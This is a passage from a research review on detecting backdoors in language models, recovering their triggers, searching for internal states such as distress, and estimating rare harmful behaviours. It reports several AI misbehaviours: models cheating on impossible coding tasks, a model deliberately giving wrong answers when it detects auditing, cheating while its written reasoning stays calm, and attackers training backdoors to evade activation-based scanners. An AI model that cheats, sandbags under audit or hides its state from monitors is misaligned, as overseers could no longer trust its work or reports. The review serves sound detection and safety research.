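The training data made leaking more likely than it might be in practice, because half of the examples contained the trigger, always word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the idea on a backdoor where only about 5% of the examples set off the behaviour and the trigger had no fixed wording. Only one of 512 short samples drawn from the model had anything to do with the trigger. The test didn't cover the whole scanner and used one sampling setting instead of 510. But a method that relies on repeated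 strings will struggle if the training data never repeats one.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for prompts on which the suspect model computes something unusual. They take a clean public model, the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary chatbot conversations. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the conversations almost certainly never set it off. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

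score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x))]

A prompt on which the two models still agree scores close to zero. The searcher reads the prompts with the highest scores, looking for what they have in common.

The triggers themselves are unlikely to be among the test prompts, but related prompts often are, and these score highly too. For example, one of the test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the test prompts, in 518 groups of ten, without being told about any backdoor. The group about Harry Potter in general scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with other fictional series scored about 3, although neither sets off the backdoor.

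With 518 groups, we would expect about one to score above 3 standard deviations by chance (a normal distribution gives 0.7), so the second result would be weak evidence by itself. A score of 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The method also separated the parts of a combined trigger. One model argues for redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people who call themselves civil rights lawyers both scored about 3. On a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, and again none of them set off the backdoor. This is an advantage over methods that give no information until they produce the bad behaviour.

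The method works less well for arbitrary strings, which have no related prompts. Two of the test models comply with any harmful request that ends with a secret password. The method couldn't find the password, but requests about explosives, cyberattacks and threats ranked highest, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. Some of the difference from the anchor might have another cause, because the anchor had learned to refuse from different training.

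A few other limitations affect how much weight the results can bear:

- The researchers added some groups by hand because they were close to a trigger, although they chose only topics that they would expect in any large collection.
- All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.
- The method needs a suitable anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor for a Qwen suspect, the rankings were still better than chance but much worse than with a Qwen anchor.

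Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. This damaged the Harry Potter backdoor, which they take as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. But in one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518. An attacker might well accept a less reliable backdoor if it makes the clue easier to overlook.

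### Training the model to name its trigger

Asking a model to name its trigger usually fails. The model has learned that the trigger leads to a behaviour, but models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to name their triggers, and none of the guesses had anything in common with the right answer.

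They then trained the model in two stages. In the first, they reversed the training examples, so that the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt. This barely helped by itself. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the model's best guesses overlapped with the trigger by an average of only 0.02 to 0.04, on a scale where 1 is an exact match.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model reads a request that the backdoor would affect, reasons about what its trigger might be, and makes a guess. A program attaches the guess to ten such requests and counts how often the bad behaviour occurs. If A is that share and B is a bonus for short guesses, the reward is

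reward = (A + A × B) / 2

A one-token guess gets a bonus of 1, and each further token lowers the bonus by 0.025, up to a length of 20. So a five-token guess that works on eight of the ten requests has A = 0.8 and B = 0.9, and scores (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9)/2 = 0.76. A guess that never works scores 0, however short it is.

Good guesses are very rare at first. In one run, the right trigger came up 13 times, but too far apart for the model to learn from it, and the reward levelled off at about 0.3. Shen and colleagues therefore store promising guesses and feed them back into later steps. With this change, the reward often jumped from near zero to a high value within a short stretch of training.

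The tests covered five backdoors, including one that needs four particular words in the right order. After training, the best of the model's five guesses had an average overlap with the true trigger of 0.54 to 1.0, depending on the backdoor. The lowest figure was for a trigger of ten identical characters. The model settled on five of those characters, which also activated the backdoor.

Shen and colleagues describe this as self-awareness, but a simpler explanation also fits the evidence. The reward comes from testing guesses, so the training is partly a trial-and-error search that draws its guesses from the model's memory of its training data. The reversed examples seem to make that memory usable, since reinforcement learning failed without them. Those examples include the poisoned data, so a company that trained the model could provide them, but someone who downloaded the finished model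 could not. Anyone who has the poisoned data could also search it directly for the trigger.

### Does the searcher have to know the behaviour?

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. They argue that models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. If "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes the model answer in Spanish, that phrase is mechanically a trigger, and a search for triggers in general would find countless others like it. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so defenders can't find it unless they know what to look for.

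The second argument is too strong. A backdoor has to be stored in the weights, and both methods that don't start from the behaviour find traces of it there. Bullwinkel and colleagues find memorised examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues find unusual processing on related prompts. A careful attacker might remove some of these traces, but most of the models tested had them.

The first argument holds up better, and the Microsoft scanner is less of a counterexample than it seems. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. That is true of the leaking step, which would work the same way for any behaviour. But the final test checks whether answers become alike for one backdoor and whether the code is vulnerable for the other. The prompts and loss weights also differ. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made a model slightly biased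 against some job applicants, even if the scanner had found its trigger. The researchers say one could add tests for other behaviours, but whoever writes them has to know which behaviours to include.

Haselhorst and colleagues assume less, using one procedure and one set of prompts for backdoors, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance on tests. But the output is a ranking of prompts, and a person has to decide whether those at the top point to something bad. In Qwen 2.5, questions about politically sensitive topics in China ranked highest, but the comparison can't show whether anyone put that difference there on purpose.

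A searcher can find suspicious inputs without knowing the planted behaviour, but needs some idea of what counts as bad to tell a backdoor from a harmless quirk. This may not be very restrictive in practice, because the behaviours that would matter are far easier to list than the triggers. A developer can test each suspicious input for many such behaviours, including writing insecure code and complying with dangerous requests.

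### Is the exact trigger needed?

An approximate trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor. Several of the strings the Microsoft scanner found look nothing like the real trigger. On one Llama model, a vertical bar followed by "How does the e" produced the insult every time, probably because the real one also starts with a bar. On a Phi model trained to write insecure code in 2024, a fragment of program code more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. An attacker could make this harder by training the model to ignore approximate triggers.

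Whether training removes a backdoor depends heavily on which triggers the search has found. Shen and colleagues trained models to behave well on triggers recovered by different methods. The original attack succeeded at most about 5% of the time on each of the five backdoors after training on triggers from their own method, but still succeeded between 36% and 100% of the time after training on strings from GCG. A general jailbreak can produce the same behaviour as the trigger without activating the backdoor, so training against it leaves the backdoor largely intact.

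Even finding the exact trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers in which a small change to any picture makes the model assign it to a class chosen by the attacker. They argue that training creates a region of internal representations that lead to this class, and that the planted trigger is only one way of reaching that region. Part of their argument is that a useful trigger has to survive compression and resizing, so slightly altered versions of it must also work.

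To find less obvious alternatives, they calculate a backdoor direction d, the difference in means between pictures with and without the trigger, scaled to length 1. Starting from a clean picture x, they change its pixels a little at a time to increase

J(x) = log p(target class | x) + β φ(x)·d

where φ(x) is the picture's internal representation and β sets how much the direction counts. A limit on how far each pixel can move keeps the change small. The researchers then applied three defences that brought the original trigger's success rate down to the level of chance. The alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time.

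A high success rate doesn't show that the changes use the backdoor, because small, carefully calculated changes can also fool classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues therefore also measure whether the changes move the representation along d. The changes are also calculated separately for each picture, whereas the attacker's original trigger is a fixed recipe that works on any picture. It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models, where an attacker has to choose whole tokens and can't adjust them by tiny amounts.

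An alternative trigger could be useful for building a state-conditional defence. Kim and colleagues' method for removing backdoors starts from activations with and without the trigger. A detector could start from the same data, using any string that reliably puts the model in the same state as the original trigger. But a string that produces the same behaviour through a different state would give the wrong direction, and the resulting detector might miss the real backdoor. Abad and colleagues can check which kind of string they have found because they calculate d from the original trigger. A searcher who has found only a substitute can't make this check.

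## How would one search for ordinary situations that bring the state about?

One would start with real conversations, rank them by a rough measure of the state, and test which features of the highest-ranked ones bring the state about. Unlike a backdoor search, this search has no single right answer, because nobody planted a trigger and many unrelated situations may produce the same state.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bad contexts" for changes to a prompt that make a model behave badly. A developer can easily confirm a bad context by running the model on it and reading the reply, but finding one is hard because there are far too many possible contexts to try.

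With enough optimisation, somebody can find an input that makes almost any model say almost anything. GCG found such inputs for the backdoored models without finding the planted trigger. A developer therefore can't expect a search to find nothing, and one bad input is weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use. It is more useful to look for inputs that bring the state about when the user isn't trying to break the model. These can't be sharply separated from attacks, since some jailbreaks read like normal prose and some ordinary users write strange messages.

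### What should the search maximise?

The search needs a score that rewards both the state and plausible text. For a text x of n tokens, this can be

J(x) = f(x) + λ × (1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here f(x) is the strength of the state, such as the reading along a distress direction. The second term is the average log probability that a language model gives to each token, and λ is its weight. The table shows scores for three invented candidates.

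| Candidate | f(x) | Average log probability | J, λ = 0 | J, λ = 0.5 | J, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking tokens | 9 | −12 | 9 | 3 | −51 |
| A plausible complaint | 6 | −4 | 6 | 4 | −14 |
| One word repeated | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |

The search picks the complaint only at the middle setting of the second term's weight. Without that term, it picks gibberish that no user would type, and if the weight is too high, it picks very predictable text unrelated to the state.

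Adding the two terms makes sense if f(x) is the log probability that x produces the state and the second term is the log probability that a user sends x, because their sum is then the log probability of both happening. Maximising the sum finds the single input that accounts for the most real cases. In practice, a language model's probabilities are only a rough guide to what users send.

Graham and colleagues tested several search methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal was to find fluent text that strongly activates one chosen direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They started from evolutionary prompt optimisation, which changes one token at a time, as GCG does, but keeps the best candidate for each of several values of λ. In their best version, a second model periodically rewrites the tokens that contribute least.

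This version produced a stronger activation than GPT-4o's prompts on 98.6% of the directions, although GPT-4o had a description of each direction and examples of text that activates it. This version also beat the strongest examples from a training corpus on 96.9% of the directions. The comparison counted only texts that were roughly as predictable as human writing.

A search like this can also show that a direction doesn't mean what its label suggests. One direction seemed to represent recent celebrities, but the search activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. A developer could check a distress direction the same way before trusting it.

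The search can also raise the score without finding the kind of situation intended. In one task, the goal was to edit a story about a healthcare plan so that the next word would be "rash" instead of "sound". The search added shingles, fever and a headache, which made "rash" likely as a skin condition rather than as a description of the plan. A search for situations that trigger distress could similarly settle on medical vocabulary, so somebody has to read the results.

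### The circle between search and detection

The score f(x) has to come from a detector, and training a detector requires examples of the state. If the state is rare, somebody has to search for those examples first.

Graham and colleagues ran into this problem with a model trained to give wrong answers whenever a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. When they searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, they never found anything resembling the audit logs. They then trained a probe to recognise the audit condition and searched along its direction instead. This produced text much closer to the real trigger and brought out the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But they had trained the probe on examples of the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown situation wouldn't have.

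Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe the same difficulty for rare events in general. The ideal guide for a search would give, at each point in the text, the probability that the event will eventually happen. But before the first token, this probability is the overall probability of the event, which is what they are trying to estimate. Learning an approximation from examples also takes a lot of computation, because the examples are as rare as the event.

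A developer can start from behaviour, which they can often check without a detector. A program can check whether a model cheated on a coding task, and another language model can rate how distressed a reply sounds. The developer can use the cases found this way to build a rough first direction, rank new conversations with it, check the behaviour in those, and rebuild the direction from the larger set.

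A direction built only from openly distressed replies might miss cases where the state doesn't show in the text. When Anthropic steered Claude towards desperation, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm. Some of the examples used to build the direction will also be mislabelled, since a model can cheat or write sad sentences without being in the state.

Repeating the process can make both problems worse, because each round adds more of what the direction already detects. The developer should therefore also read some random conversations in each round. Bad behaviour with a low reading is especially useful to find, because either the detector missed the state or the behaviour has another cause.

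### A search from start to finish

Suppose a developer has 100,000 logged conversations and a rough distress direction. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer takes a reading along that direction each time the model is about to reply, then ranks the conversations by their highest reading, because the state may be brief.

The next step is to read the top 500 conversations and, for comparison, 500 chosen at random. Of the top 500, 210 involve a user describing their own grief, 130 are fiction, 90 involve a user who keeps rejecting the model's work, and 70 have no clear pattern. Only 5 of the random conversations involve repeated rejection, so it is 18 times as common among the top 500.

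The grief and fiction groups may reflect somebody else's distress. In Ferrara's tests, the late-layer pain direction responded more to abuse of a coworker than to abuse of the assistant. The developer should still check how the model behaves in the grief and fiction conversations, but repeated rejection looks like the more promising trigger to investigate.

The developer now takes a typical conversation from that group, a coding task that can't be done honestly, changes one feature at a time, and runs each version 100 times. Readings are in standard deviations above the average conversation.

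| Version | Average reading | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Original: impossible task, seven curt rejections | 2.1 | 24 |
| One rejection instead of seven | 0.5 | 4 |
| Friendly rejections | 2.0 | 22 |
| Solvable task, seven mistaken rejections | 1.9 | 7 |
| Original, distress direction removed | – | 10 |
| Original, random direction removed | 2.1 | 23 |

The number of rejections affects both the state and the cheating, but their tone hardly affects either. Making the task solvable barely lowers the distress reading but greatly reduces the cheating, presumably because the model can then finish honestly. A gate based only on the distress direction would therefore intervene in many conversations where the model was unlikely to cheat.

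Removing the direction cuts cheating from 24 of 100 runs to 10, while removing a random direction makes almost no difference. This suggests that the state causes some, but not all, of the cheating. With this many runs, a difference of less than about 12 could easily be chance. The developer should also check that the model can still write code with the direction removed, because losing that ability would also reduce cheating.

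Changing one feature at a time can miss combinations. If distress appears only when both the task is impossible and the user mentions a deadline, neither change alone will produce it.

### Searching for kinds of conversation

A single prompt, however plausible, accounts for very little real use. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles.

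One model proposes a category of queries, and another writes varied examples. The model under test answers them, and a third model scores how badly each answer violates a chosen principle, such as not being sexist. The category's score combines the scores of its queries. A filter also measures how explicitly each query asks for bad behaviour, so that the search favours failures the query didn't request.

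Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of improving the categories. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes them. The other takes the highest-scoring individual queries so far, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests the resulting category and variations of it. In every setting the researchers tested, across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found worse violations than random sampling did with the same number of queries. The second method usually improved faster.

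Some of the combinations would have been hard to guess. When asked about future technology, the model was much more likely to claim that AI will rule humanity if the user wrote in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. In another case, a user asked for funny course names for a graduation party, and the model suggested sexist ones.

The same method could search for a state if a detector replaced the model that scores violations. The search would then be subject to the detector's errors, and optimisation would tend to find inputs that score highly because of them. It would be safer to base the main score on behaviour and use the detector as a second measure.

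The number of failures to expect from a category depends on how common the category is as well as on its score. If a category makes up one query in 100,000 and a fifth of its queries go wrong, 100 million queries will produce about 200 failures from that category.

### How repeated rejection distresses Gemma

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) followed several of these steps with a real model. Users had reported that Google's Gemini models sometimes wrote self-loathing messages when they failed at a task. The researchers turned these reports into a test in which a user repeatedly rejects the model's answer, whatever it says. The tasks included impossible number puzzles, simple factual questions and prompts from real users.

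They tested nine models from seven families and collected 4,000 replies from each. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high. A second language model's ratings were within one point of Claude's on 78% of a sample.

Over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a high rating when the model was given impossible puzzles and seven neutral rejections, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. With the real users' prompts, no model reached 5 before the third turn, so single-question tests would have missed nearly all of the high ratings.

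What triggers the state also depends on the model's training. Soligo and colleagues reworded the openings of distressed replies and had several models continue them. When the opening was still neutral, Gemma's chat version became highly distressed in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model. The chat versions of Qwen and OLMo did so in 0%. A developer should therefore repeat the search after each major round of training.

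To reduce the distress, the researchers trained Gemma using direct preference optimisation (DPO), pairing 280 frustrated replies to the puzzles with calmer ones. The share of replies with high ratings fell from 35% to 0.3% across the tests, including on ordinary questions that the training hadn't covered, and scores on maths and reasoning tests didn't fall. Training Gemma just to imitate calm replies didn't work, and one version made the distress slightly worse.

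DPO was much better at preventing distress than at ending it. When the researchers started the fine-tuned model partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still had a high distress rating.

They also looked for changes inside the model by converting its activations at each layer into scores for every token in its vocabulary, then measuring how far about 1,200 emotional tokens scored above their usual level. In 12 distressed conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above usual in the original model and about 0.5 in the fine-tuned model reading the same text. The original model's scores were already high before the first emotional word, which is the kind of early signal a gate would need.

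A second experiment fine-tuned only some of Gemma's layers. Changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing all of them, but changing only the last 20 did not. This makes it less likely that the training merely taught Gemma to hide its distress at the final step.

The evidence is still indirect. The internal measure tracks how strongly the activations favour emotional words, and the training discouraged Gemma from writing such words. If the state continued without favouring emotional words, the measure would miss it. The behavioural ratings are also imperfect, since one "calm" training example rated 0 includes "I feel terrible".

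Soligo and colleagues show clearly what triggers distressed replies in Gemma, but not how much harm a gate would prevent. Most of the distress they found was self-criticism, although Gemini sometimes refused to continue. They also did not remove a distress direction to see what else changed.

### When can a search stop?

A search that finds no cases doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose a developer checks 3,000 random conversations and finds the state in none of them. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so 100 million conversations could include up to 100,000 cases. To lower that limit to 100 cases, the developer would have to check 3 million conversations and find no cases.

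This assumes the check never misses the state. If it catches only 80% of cases, the limit after 3,000 clean conversations rises from 100,000 to 125,000.

The sample also has to resemble real use. If it leaves out a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of real use, it gives no information about those conversations, and the model could be in the state in all of them. For the same reason, ten thousand failed attempts to distress a model with clever prompts may be reassuring, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary use distresses it.

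*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gets closer to real use by starting from recent conversations with an existing model. It removes the existing model's last reply from each conversation and has a new model write that reply instead. It then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts how often each kind occurs.

This method could miss a state that builds up over several turns, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. A new model as easily distressed as Gemma would be given a history of calm replies and would write only one of its own. To detect this buildup, the developer would have to let the new model write every reply and have another model play the user, which makes the conversation less realistic.

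The forecasts have held up fairly well for common misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the tests used about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5 models, and the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could see data on its real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, and the method becomes less precise as events get rarer. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators usually can't see real conversations, so few people besides the developer can run this kind of search.

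A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to find the chance that the next distressed conversation will have a new kind of trigger. If random sampling has found 200 distressed conversations, and 6 of them have a kind of trigger that has appeared only once, that chance is about 6/200, or 3%. Like the 3/n rule, this estimate applies only to the population that the developer sampled.

Deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement, not calculation. The possibility of 100,000 cases of mild frustration might not justify further searching, but the possibility of 100 cases of a state that often leads to blackmail probably would.

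### Estimating rarer events

Several methods can estimate probabilities too small to measure by simple counting. Some account for randomness in the model's replies to a fixed prompt, and others account for variation between prompts.

Whether a model gives a harmful answer to a request can depend on chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When the model always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

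To avoid taking so many samples, they steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering, a technique known as importance sampling. If p(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y and q(y) is the steered copy's, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] × harmful(yᵢ)

where harmful(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 250 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. The steering only helps to find the harmful answers, so the result describes the model in its natural condition.

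The same calculation could estimate how often a prompt leads to a state if a detector's output replaced the harm rating. It would count everything the detector flags, including false alarms. The method also requires the model's weights and examples of the state from which to build the steering direction.

The estimate can be far off if the steered copy rarely writes some answers that account for much of the original model's risk. A sample may contain none of these answers, which makes the estimate too low, or it may contain one with a very large weight, which makes the estimate too high. Angell and colleagues could check their results against 10,000 ordinary samples, but that is too few to confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000.

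Yang and colleagues checked much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They make the event more common by adjusting the model's weights instead of steering it. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as simple sampling, even counting the training. The method needs a score that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to the event, but it doesn't need examples of the event. For a state such as distress, that score would probably have to come from a detector. They tested only two small models, and even a good estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

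An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 10 million to 28%. A developer therefore also has to sample many prompts.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, generate similar prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top 10%, and after three stages 40 of 100 prompts produce the target behaviour, its probability is

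0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004

Eshra and colleagues' method estimated the probability of excessively long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 tests and without access to the models' weights. But it builds its prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a scale on which results get gradually worse, and it could miss a state that appears suddenly.

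Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a sample of queries to a much larger number. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour, then calculate

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory suggests that, under certain conditions, the highest ψ in a large sample rises by about the same amount each time the sample grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about one in 460 (an exponent of about 2.7), and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about one in 60.

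Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten most dangerous queries in the sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

In those tests, the small and large sets came from the same source, so they were similar by design. A developer can't count on this, because users change what they ask after a release. The forecast also depends on the trend continuing beyond the sample. If a model becomes distressed only after 50 turns, and no conversation in the sample is that long, the forecast will miss that distress.
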